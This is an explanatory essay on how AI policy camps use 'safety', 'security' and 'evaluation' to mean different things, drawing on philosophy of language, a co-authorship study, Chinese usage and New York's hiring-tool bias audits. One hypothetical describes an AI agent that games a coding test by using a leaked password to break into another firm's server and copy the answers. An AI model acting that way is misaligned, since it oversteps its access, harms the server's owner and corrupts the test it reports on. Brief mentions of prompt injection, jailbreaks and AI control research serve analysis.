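# How AI policy camps use the same words to mean different things

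## What does it mean for two camps to share a word but not a policy?

People who disagree sharply about artificial intelligence (AI) policy all endorse safety, security, evaluation and transparency, but they often want different things done under those names. The four words recur in the names and founding papers of the AI institutes that several governments have set up since 2023, and in the debates around them. These institutes are small public bodies that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and write guidance for others who test them. Britain founded the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States followed with its own AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence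 (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

Civil rights lawyers, researchers who fear human extinction, intelligence officials, software lobbyists and critics of "woke" chatbots could all endorse the sentence "government should evaluate advanced AI". But if each group had the money to act on it, they would hire different staff to run different tests.

| Camp | What its evaluators would do | A result that would alarm it |
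| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness and accountability | Run bias audits on systems that already screen tenants, job applicants or benefit claims | The system turns down equally qualified women more often than men |
| Catastrophic risk | Run dangerous-capability evaluations on frontier models before release | A novice gets much further towards a pathogen with the model than without it |
| National security | Test American models for use in cyberattacks and weapons design, and assess rival countries' models | A rival's model matches the best American one, or carries a hidden flaw into government networks |
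| Innovation and competitiveness | Develop common measurements that firms can use to show customers how well a product works | Every state demands its own incompatible test |
| Opponents of ideological bias and censorship | Check answers to political questions for slant and needless refusals | The model declines to discuss a lawful opinion, or lectures the user about it |

Organisations have signed statements much like this one. In April 2024, more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency and parent of the US institute (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). The organisers included the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk, and BSA, a software trade association. In July, fifty groups signed a letter supporting a statutory basis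 for the US institute, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) said they had "a wide range of AI policy goals". One reason they gave was that a statute would keep companies of all sizes, and other interested parties, involved in drafting standards. A trade association and a safety group can both accept that reason without agreeing on which tests a model should have to pass.

By October the coalition supporting the AI Safety Institute had grown to over 60 signatories, from technology giants to leaders of the movement for AI safeguards, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Public Knowledge, one of the signatories, describes the institute's task in *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization* as research, deployment, and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation of the resilience of AI systems".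 Testing before release is fairly definite, but "resilience" could mean resilience to hackers, skewed data or bioterrorists.

NIST has since used the word "evaluation" for at least two of the table's programmes. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In November it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. ("SI" is "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.) A good score on the first kind of evaluation helps sell a model, while a high score on the second is a warning that the model could help people do harm.

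### Five camps

A camp, here, is a group with a common view of which AI problem matters most. People and bodies can belong to several.

The fairness and accountability camp starts from the harm AI systems do now, especially to people who were already disadvantaged. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its academic wing to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Scholars in that tradition think a discriminatory system reproduces old inequities at scale rather than simply malfunctioning, and they ask whose values it serves. The remedies include regulation and a say for the people affected, as well as technical fixes. Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, is representative of this camp. Its Logan Koepke asked, in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*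 (2026), what role government testing plays if the largest companies evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators.

The catastrophic risk camp worries about harm on the largest scale, mostly from AI systems more capable than today's. Such a system might help someone make a biological weapon, or might pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Roytburg and Miller trace the camp's ideas to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Center for AI Safety represents the camp in Washington. Its one-sentence statement of May 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

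National security officials worry about what rivals and attackers can do with AI, and about who is ahead. Their most prominent body is now the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in autumn 2026 under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to keep the United States dominant in AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who is closer to the fairness camp, told the Associated Press that the administration is framing model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

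The innovation and competitiveness camp worries instead that heavy, unclear or inconsistent rules will stop people from building or buying products. It does not oppose testing itself. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, co-led the October 2024 letter. Common standards lower the cost of selling software, and firms would rather help write them than have others do it.

Opponents of ideological bias and censorship think developers, under pressure from activists or officials, have trained political opinions into their models. The White House took up this cause in July 2025 with Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

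These groups overlap. Catastrophic risk researchers and national security officials both want to know whether a model helps with bioweapons and cyberattacks. Industry and the security agencies both talk about American leadership. Fairness advocates and critics of "woke" AI disagree about almost everything, but both object to values that a developer has built in without telling anyone. A tester could use the same method for either group, changing one detail of a question, such as the applicant's sex or the politician's party, and comparing the answers.

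Roytburg and Miller measured how separate two of the camps are in academia. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same category, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between categories. But Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers with lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to screen out irrelevant papers, so they measured vocabulary as much as belief. The divide is also incomplete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had matched terms from both lists.

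### Label, content and shared content

A *label* is a word or name that several AI policy camps endorse, such as "safety" or "evaluation". Its *content* is the tests, duties, risks or institutions that a camp wants the label to cover. *Shared content* is the content that every camp in question includes.

In the October 2024 letter, the shared term was "AI Safety Institute". The camps agreed on little more than a permanent body inside NIST that would test systems before release. Each camp had its own position on which tests to run and what should happen after a bad result.

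The shared meaning of a word is what every camp in question would insist on, so it depends on which camps are included. Catastrophic risk researchers and security officials would both insist that "evaluation" include tests of whether a model can help with weapons. If the fairness camp and the critics of censorship are added, all four may agree only that somebody outside the company should examine the model. A claim of consensus on AI safety therefore means little until the speaker lists who is in the consensus.

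### Ambiguous, vague or contested

A word can leave a policy unspecified in several ways, each with a different remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes the main ones with everyday examples. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has distinct meanings, an animal and a piece of sports equipment, while "bald" is vague because it has one meaning with an unclear border, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

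"Bias" is ambiguous in AI policy. The fairness camp uses it to mean different outcomes for groups such as sexes or races, while critics of "woke" AI use it to mean political slant. A rule that vendors must "test for bias" doesn't specify which kind, and a product could pass one test and fail the other. "Advanced AI", by contrast, is vague. It clearly covers this month's strongest model, but last year's mid-sized model is a borderline case. A drafter can fix the ambiguity of "bias" with a definition and the vagueness of "advanced AI" with a threshold, even an arbitrary one.

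"Evaluate", in the sentence that everyone could sign, is probably just general and has neither of these problems. The encyclopedia's example is "I ordered filet mignon", which leaves open whether the meat should come cooked or raw. The words mean the same thing at a butcher's and in a restaurant, but the restaurant customer will object if the waiter brings a raw steak. A mandate to "evaluate" AI can likewise pass with the details left open, and the camps will disagree when they see the first test plan.

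In a harder case, people know that they use a word differently and still won't give it up. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no scores or judges. Each team perfects one style of bowling, such as bowling for speed or for direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. Pointing out that one team is the fastest and another the straightest doesn't end the argument, because each side thinks its own measure is the right one. Gallie thought that "art", "democracy" and "social justice" work like this.

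Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept. It must praise an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and the achievement must be open to change as circumstances change. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the concept. Gallie added the last two conditions to rule out plain confusion, where one word covers two ideas and the speakers would do better with two words. All the parties must look back to a common exemplar whose authority they accept, as democrats of many kinds look back to the French Revolution, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

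"AI safety" easily meets the first five conditions. It is a term of praise, it covers many harms that people rank differently, the systems keep changing, and the camps know about each other. The sixth condition, a common exemplar, is doubtful. The two academic traditions that Roytburg and Miller describe have separate ancestors, and researchers in one don't treat the other's as models. One candidate is the safety record of older engineering, such as the car crash tests to which the Associated Press compared AI testing. Fairness and catastrophic risk researchers might both accept it, but it is less clear that a critic of censorship would. On Gallie's terms, then, "AI safety" looks partly contested and partly just confused. Those terms are themselves hard to pin down. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's thesis, Joonas Pennanen (2021) blames the thesis's obscurity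 for the diverging interpretations that followed.

### Banning the word

*Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 article by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a more practical tool. On his account, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this, the parties stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to settle the original question too. The dispute is substantive if such a sentence exists and merely verbal if not. For example, two astronomers who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else once they stop using the word "planet". Chalmers allows an exception for very basic terms, such as "good", because banning them may leave people unable to state a real disagreement.

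The ban has to extend to synonyms, because replacing "safety" with "trustworthiness" would achieve nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes much the same exercise in an essay collected on the site Read the Sequences, and he warns against inventing a new word to use instead.

Suppose a fairness researcher holds that bias audits are AI safety work, and a catastrophic risk researcher denies it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found several definitions of the field in circulation. One covers any work that aims to reduce harm from AI systems, while another covers catastrophic harm from future systems. A third makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which excludes both philosophical arguments about superintelligence and proposals to license large models. Chalmers advises numbering the meanings in such cases. If the first two are called safety-1 and safety-2, both researchers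 can agree that bias audits serve safety-1 and do little for safety-2. This resolves the dispute if they disagreed only about what the word means.

Often the camps disagree about more than the word. They could still dispute whether the US institute should put bias audits ahead of uplift tests, even if nobody used the word "safety". The institute gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, so time spent on one programme is taken from the other. Roytburg and Miller report two arguments about this kind of trade-off. Critics of the catastrophic risk camp say that its focus on improbable disasters draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Critics of the fairness camp answer that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Neither complaint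 depends on the word "safety". The first depends partly on how likely the disasters are, which is a question of fact, and partly on how much weight to give future harm against present harm.

Other disputes also survive the ban. If a critic who says that "safety training is censorship" gives up both nouns, people will still disagree about whether a company should train its model to refuse lawful but offensive requests. Without the word "security", Toh and the administration would still disagree about whether the government should explain its decisions about AI models in public. Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between two people and a substantive one between two others.

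Chalmers designed his method for disputes, but he also mentions the reverse case, in which people appear to agree only because they understand a key word differently. Banning the word works there too. If "safety" and "resilience" were struck from the October 2024 letter, the signatories would still agree that Congress should give a testing body a permanent home at NIST. But if two of them, the Center for AI Safety and a software trade association, each had to list the body's first ten tests without using either word, their lists would probably differ.

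The choice of words still matters. Chalmers points out that what counts as "marriage" or "torture" may be a verbal question and still change people's lives, because laws and attitudes depend on the answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about their own field, where the definition affects which research gets priority and whom officials consult as experts. For that reason, they want a broad definition that includes research on both social and catastrophic harms. Someone who accepts every fact in the dispute over bias audits can therefore still have good reason to argue about whether the audits count as "AI safety", since if Congress funds "AI safety", the definition affects who can apply for the money.

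## What do the camps mean by "AI safety" and "AI security"?

People in AI policy use "safety" in at least five ways. The broadest, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, covers any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It would include efforts to stop a hiring tool from marking down women or a model from helping terrorists make nerve gas.

Researchers in the catastrophic risk camp often use "AI safety" to mean only the prevention of disasters from future systems, a usage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception. Some use it interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

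On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. A safety engineer lists the ways a system could cause harm, estimates how likely each one is and recommends changes that lower the total risk. Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed such an approach in 2023, partly to bring ethics and safety researchers together. This approach should also suit the innovation camp, since a firm can follow it without taking a view on extinction or racial justice.

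Child protection groups usually use "AI safety" to mean online safety. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses "safety" in this sense, requiring social media and search companies to deal with illegal material and protect children from harmful content. Applied to chatbots, online safety means age checks, limits on sexual content and a sensible response when a teenager mentions suicide. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) noted that, for some people, "AI safety" had grown to include emotional harm, which the advocacy group called a highly partisan issue.

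Some critics think "safety" is a polite word for speech control, so they call safety training censorship. The label does cover different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. A developer can use similar methods to suppress both, and call both results "safety". Someone who wants a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions but not requests for hate speech therefore can't simply be for or against "safety training".

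One person can also hold two of these meanings at once. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. They explain such cases by distinguishing a group's *manifest* concept, the one its members think they are using, from its *operative* concept, the one that determines how they apply the word. They argue that many safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice treat bias and privacy as marginal. A fairness advocate who signs a statement on "AI safety" because the published definition is broad may later find that funders award grants according to the operative concept.

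### Should the word be broad?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use what philosophers call conceptual engineering to defend the broad meaning. They ask which concept of "AI safety" would be best to have, rather than what the term really means. They think a good concept should explain why the standard research programmes belong to one field, and that using it should help reduce harm from AI.

They think the Catastrophic Conception explains the field badly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it isn't specifically about catastrophe. Research on how to train a model with human feedback, or how to interpret its internal workings, can help prevent slurs as well as sabotage. Some feared catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI could damage democratic processes so badly that people permanently lose political power. The Engineering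 Conception also explains the field badly, because it excludes philosophers and people who design licensing schemes.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects, and chooses which experts to consult, by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third insists on engineering methods. They argue that the first would probably prevent the most harm because it never dismisses a good project for being the wrong kind. They add that the Catastrophic Conception encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run nearly the same experiments on a current model, but only the team that talked about future systems would get credit for safety research. Companies could also talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation.

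The conclusions are that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, that researchers studying either kind of harm should publish in the same places, and that safety funders should support work that makes no claim about extinction.

Even this broad meaning leaves out part of what the fairness camp wants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that harm reduction doesn't naturally include questions about who may legitimately hold power, or transparency valued for its own sake. Accountability, they say, aims mainly at justice for people AI has already harmed. Much of a civil rights lawyer's work might therefore still fall outside the field.

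The first argument for a narrow meaning is that it keeps the field focused. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give their broad community an advantage by assuming it already knows how to rank every project by expected harm prevented. Real funders lack such a ranking and have to compare, say, a small and disputed chance of a man-made pandemic with thousands of loan applications that a biased system wrongly rejects. To the worry that catastrophic risks would lose out, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on them would still come first if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't. Many catastrophic risk researchers suspect it does, and broadening the term won't settle the disagreement.

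Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that technical work is easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. They offer this as a point in favor of the broad meaning, but I expect it also counts against that meaning. A funder who ranks projects by results might neglect rare disasters because nobody can show that a project prevented one.

The camps also use different methods. An auditor who checks a hiring tool needs data on real applicants and some knowledge of discrimination law. A team that measures how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen needs virologists and tight control over its results. Roytburg and Miller call the empirical standards of the two fields "almost entirely disjoint", with researchers in one attacking models to provoke failures and researchers in the other auditing them for social bias. They also think the fields could share tools, since an auditor could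 use interpretability techniques to study how a model treats different groups. The fields overlap most among people who study the insides of models and least among those who study the harms.

The strongest argument for a narrow remit is that staff are scarce, but it applies only to a particular institution. An office as small as the US institute can reasonably specialise, as a burns unit does within medicine, even if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about the field as a whole. The danger they identify arises when such an office has "AI Safety" in its name and officials treat it as the authority on every harm from AI. A more specific name would reduce that danger without hindering the office's work.

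### How separate are the researchers?

The co-authorship split that Roytburg and Miller found depends on how they sorted the papers. They used keyword lists to narrow 102,329 conference papers to 11,831. They then used the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen titles and abstracts, which removed nearly half of the remaining papers.

The second step was necessary because the keyword lists matched too many irrelevant papers. On 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the lists caught 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model did better. One human annotator agreed with 109 of 120 sampled decisions, and another agreed with 113.

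Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. A score of 1 made it a "pure" safety paper and a score of 0 a "pure" ethics paper. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

The keyword lists show how hard the words are to separate. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper that used the longer phrase could match both. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in the material a model reads, is on the safety list, though many computer scientists would classify it as security.

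Roytburg and Miller mainly measured homophily, the share of co-authorship links that stay within a category. They report 83% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These figures are consistent with each other if the calculation excludes every link to a mixed author. Mixed authors make up about half the network, so the 83% seems to describe the less mixed half of the research community. Separation within that half is substantial, since random pairing would put only about 50% of links within a category.

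The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random, the shares fell only to 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from prolific authors who would connect any two groups in this network.

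Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs connected by at most five co-authorship links. For pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, the share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. Ethics researchers are therefore less connected to one another than to safety researchers, which doesn't fit the picture of two tight-knit camps.

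Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship can't show who reads whose work. One of their proposals is a common benchmark that would require models both to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat their safeguards) and to treat social groups fairly. This benchmark would give the two camps some shared criteria, whatever they called them.

### Whose security?

"Security" has fewer critics than "safety", but people who use the word disagree about what needs protecting and from whom. In computing, it usually means protecting a system from attackers. AI security in this sense includes stopping thieves from copying a model and saboteurs from corrupting its training data.

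In government, "AI security" often means protecting the public from people who misuse AI. When the UK institute changed its name in 2025, the Center for AI Policy described its new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This meaning of "security" includes part of child safety.

National security officials also use "security" to mean national advantage. The Center for AI Policy observed that American policymakers increasingly see technology as a form of national power and want to stop China from catching up or misusing American systems. An official who thinks this way can count a better American model as a gain in security, even if a colleague who worries about misuse sees it as a new risk.

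Some researchers treat loss of control as a security problem, with the AI system as the adversary. Roytburg and Miller list "AI control" among the techniques of safety research, citing a 2024 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues subtitled *Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, where the subversion would come from the model itself. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, uses both words in its title. It covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security mitigations and incident reporting, so a company can follow it without first deciding whether a risk counts as safety or security.

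### Accident or attack

Some computer scientists prefer to distinguish the two terms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

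Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it by accident, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and knows that something went wrong if his number differs. But Eve, an attacker, can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice must calculate the number with a key that only she and Bob know. Engineers need different tools against accidents and attackers, so Lin and colleagues think that funders and regulators should keep the two problems separate.

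Their distinction depends on intent, so it does not separate the concerns of the fairness camp from those of the catastrophic risk camp. They would count both biased medical software and a future system that threatens human survival as safety problems, provided nobody intended the harm. The table applies their distinction and two of the meanings of "safety" to five cases.

| Harm | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Intended or unintended harm |
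| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hiring tool marks down women | Safety | Outside the field | Safety |
| A chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose | Safety | Outside the field | Safety |
| A spy copies a frontier model | Safety, if the copy could do harm | Safety, if the copy could help cause a disaster | Security |
| A novice asks a model with no safeguards for help with a pathogen | Safety | Safety | Unclear: the novice means harm, but nobody has attacked the model |
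| An agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to attack | Safety | Safety, as a warning of worse | Unclear: it depends on whose intent counts |

Lin and colleagues want to count deliberate misuse as a security problem. Their usual example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a chatbot's safeguards, but the novice in the table has no safeguards to get past. The formal definition of AI security covers only attacks *on* an AI system, so it leaves out misuse like the novice's, which is one of the dangers governments most often have in mind when they say "security."

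The break-in makes the distinction between safety and security even harder to draw. Suppose a software company asks an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the internet on its own, to get the highest score it can on a coding test. The agent works out that another firm's server holds the answers. It finds a password that an employee carelessly published, logs in and copies them.

The company that ran the agent sees this as a safety failure, because it gave the agent a badly specified goal and the agent caused harm that nobody at the company intended. The firm that owns the server sees a break-in. Lin and colleagues analyse a security problem as an asset, a vulnerability and an intentional adversary. Here the asset is the answers and the vulnerability is the leaked password. The agent is harder to classify as an adversary. Lin and colleagues give hackers, criminal organisations,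 state-backed groups and malicious insiders as examples, whereas the agent planned its way in but showed no evident wish to hurt the owner.

A strict reader could insist that only human intent counts, which would make the break-in a safety failure. The server's owner would then have to find out who or what had logged in before reporting it as a safety or security incident. The owner should change the password either way. The distinction is more useful to the agent's developer, who needs to retrain or restrict the agent if it acted on its own, or suspend a customer's account if the customer ordered the theft.

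So intent helps people choose a remedy, but it is a poor basis for dividing work between government offices. If one office handled accidents and another handled attacks, each could plausibly claim this case or decline it. Lin and colleagues recommend managing the two kinds of risk together because an attacker can disable a safety mechanism and a safety flaw can give an attacker a way in.

### An older argument about security

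Political scientists had a similar problem with "national security" at the start of the Cold War. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Arnold Wolfers (1952) warned that popular phrases like this may let everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One of his examples was the St Lawrence Seaway, a largely economic project. Its supporters stressed its value for wartime defence, while some opponents stressed its vulnerability to attack.

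Wolfers thought the phrase had some meaning, since people who used it generally meant protection from outside threats, usually through power. But they left open which values the country should protect, how much protection it should seek and by what means. A government might defend only its independence and territory, or its foreign investments as well. Each extra degree of security requires giving up something else that people value, and beyond some point the sacrifice is too great. Countries can also pursue security by nearly opposite means. In 1919 the French wanted lasting military superiority over Germany, while President Wilson thought that fair treatment would give Germany less reason to attack again.

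"AI security" leaves the same choices open. One official might want to restrict a rival's access to advanced chips, and another might want to negotiate limits on dangerous models with that rival. Each could accuse the other of neglecting AI security, and nobody could tell from the phrase alone who was right.

Wolfers also discussed what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma. A country that builds up its power to resist attack also looks more able to attack, so its neighbours respond and may wipe out the gain. AI models that find software flaws can create the same problem. A government can use one to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's, and a rival can't easily tell which it intends. Pursuing national advantage may therefore make the other kinds of AI security harder to achieve.

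### One word in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between them. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* are broad in much the same way. In the previous section's terms, *anquan* is probably general rather than ambiguous, because it means freedom from danger, whether the danger comes from an accident or an enemy.

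Translators don't choose consistently between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, even within a sentence. 桂畅旎 (Gui Changni, 2024) uses *anquan* twice in the opening clause of the abstract to *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究*, an article on AI governance. In the English version, AI "Safety governance" must follow "endogenous security characteristics". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the title of a Chinese national standard as *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, where "security" and "safety" again stand for the same word. In its introductory note, CSET avoids the choice by writing that the standard should improve "the safety and security" of AI services.

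The most important official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. One of them, TC260, writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. Its full name is given as the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy of the first version from SESEC, a European standards project. The Chinese word *anquan* appears in both the committee's name and the framework's title, but it is translated as "security" in the first and "safety" in the second.

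The publishers' official English text uses "safety", but other English accounts vary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the regulator's announcement as promoting consensus on "AI safety, ethics, and governance". Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) translates what appears to be the same phrase as "AI security, ethics, and regulation". Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025) uses "safety" in the framework's title, beside a link to another story that calls it a "security governance framework".

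The contents are broader than either English word suggests. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks, including politically sensitive content, flaws that spread from open-source models into other products, falling demand for labour, emotional dependence on chatbots, and help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The drafters also cover loss of human control. They want people to keep final authority over AI systems at critical stages, and suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

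Geopolitechs describes three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and derivative risks to society and the environment. China Daily presents the derivative class as new in version 2.0, but the concerns behind it are older. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage from version 1.0 about AI's effects on employment, fertility, education and the "traditional social order".

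Chinese writers can still separate kinds of *anquan* by adding another word. In its 2026 report on AI governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) contrasts AI *anquan* with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*, arguing that AI's risks take more varied forms and are harder to test for. An English translator would probably write "AI safety" but "network security" and "data security", which makes the boundary look sharper than it is in Chinese.

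Almost every camp could find something familiar in Framework 2.0. Catastrophic risk researchers would recognise the passages on weapons and loss of control, and critics of censorship would recognise the speech control. But its list of risks doesn't show which ones matter most to the Chinese government. The framework isn't binding, and Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. If China and a Western government jointly promised to strengthen "AI safety", Chinese officials could keep the promise, as they understand *anquan*, by tightening political censorship of chatbots.

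## What gets tested when a policy calls for "evaluation"?

Public bodies in the United States have asked for at least four kinds of AI evaluation since 2021: bias audits, dangerous-capability evaluations, foreign-model assessments and tests for political slant. All four commit somebody to running a test and reporting a result, which makes "evaluation" sound more definite than "safety" or "security". But each addresses a different camp's concern, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

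### Bias audits

New York City requires bias audits for some hiring software. These audits compare a system's outcomes for different groups. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool.

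The auditor works mainly from records of past applicants. For each group, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied to get the selection rate, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

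The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although the figure might be used as evidence in a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. Most readers compare the ratio with 0.80 because of the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines from 1978, which generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.80, and selecting one fewer woman would put it below that threshold. Yet with so few applicants, chance could easily produce the same gap (a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16). With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same ratio.

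The city's rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race, which can reveal a disparity that doesn't appear in the separate ratios for each. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, as do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and for race are all 1.0. But Black men and white women each have a ratio of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

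Even then, the ratio leaves out much of what the fairness camp cares about. It doesn't compare equally qualified people, so a ratio of 0.90 could conceal discrimination if the women who applied were much better qualified than the men. It can also understate a disparity when a tool accepts nearly everyone. A tool that accepts 90 of 100 women and 98 of 100 men has a ratio of 0.92, though it rejects women five times as often. A tool that picked applicants at random would usually score very well, since the ratio doesn't measure whether the people selected can do the job.

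Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if it carries enough weight in the decision, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

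Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may treat groups fairly, but an employer whose tool has a low ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits are a poor sample of the city's hiring software.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it weak. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city has one of the most precisely specified AI evaluations anywhere, down to the arithmetic, but an employer who skips it is unlikely to face consequences.

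### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause mass harm. For biological and chemical weapons, the main measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. A model can provide a lot of information about viruses but little uplift, either because the same information is easy to find online or because the hard part is careful laboratory work.

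Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues measured uplift directly in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The main measure was the share of people who completed the whole workflow.

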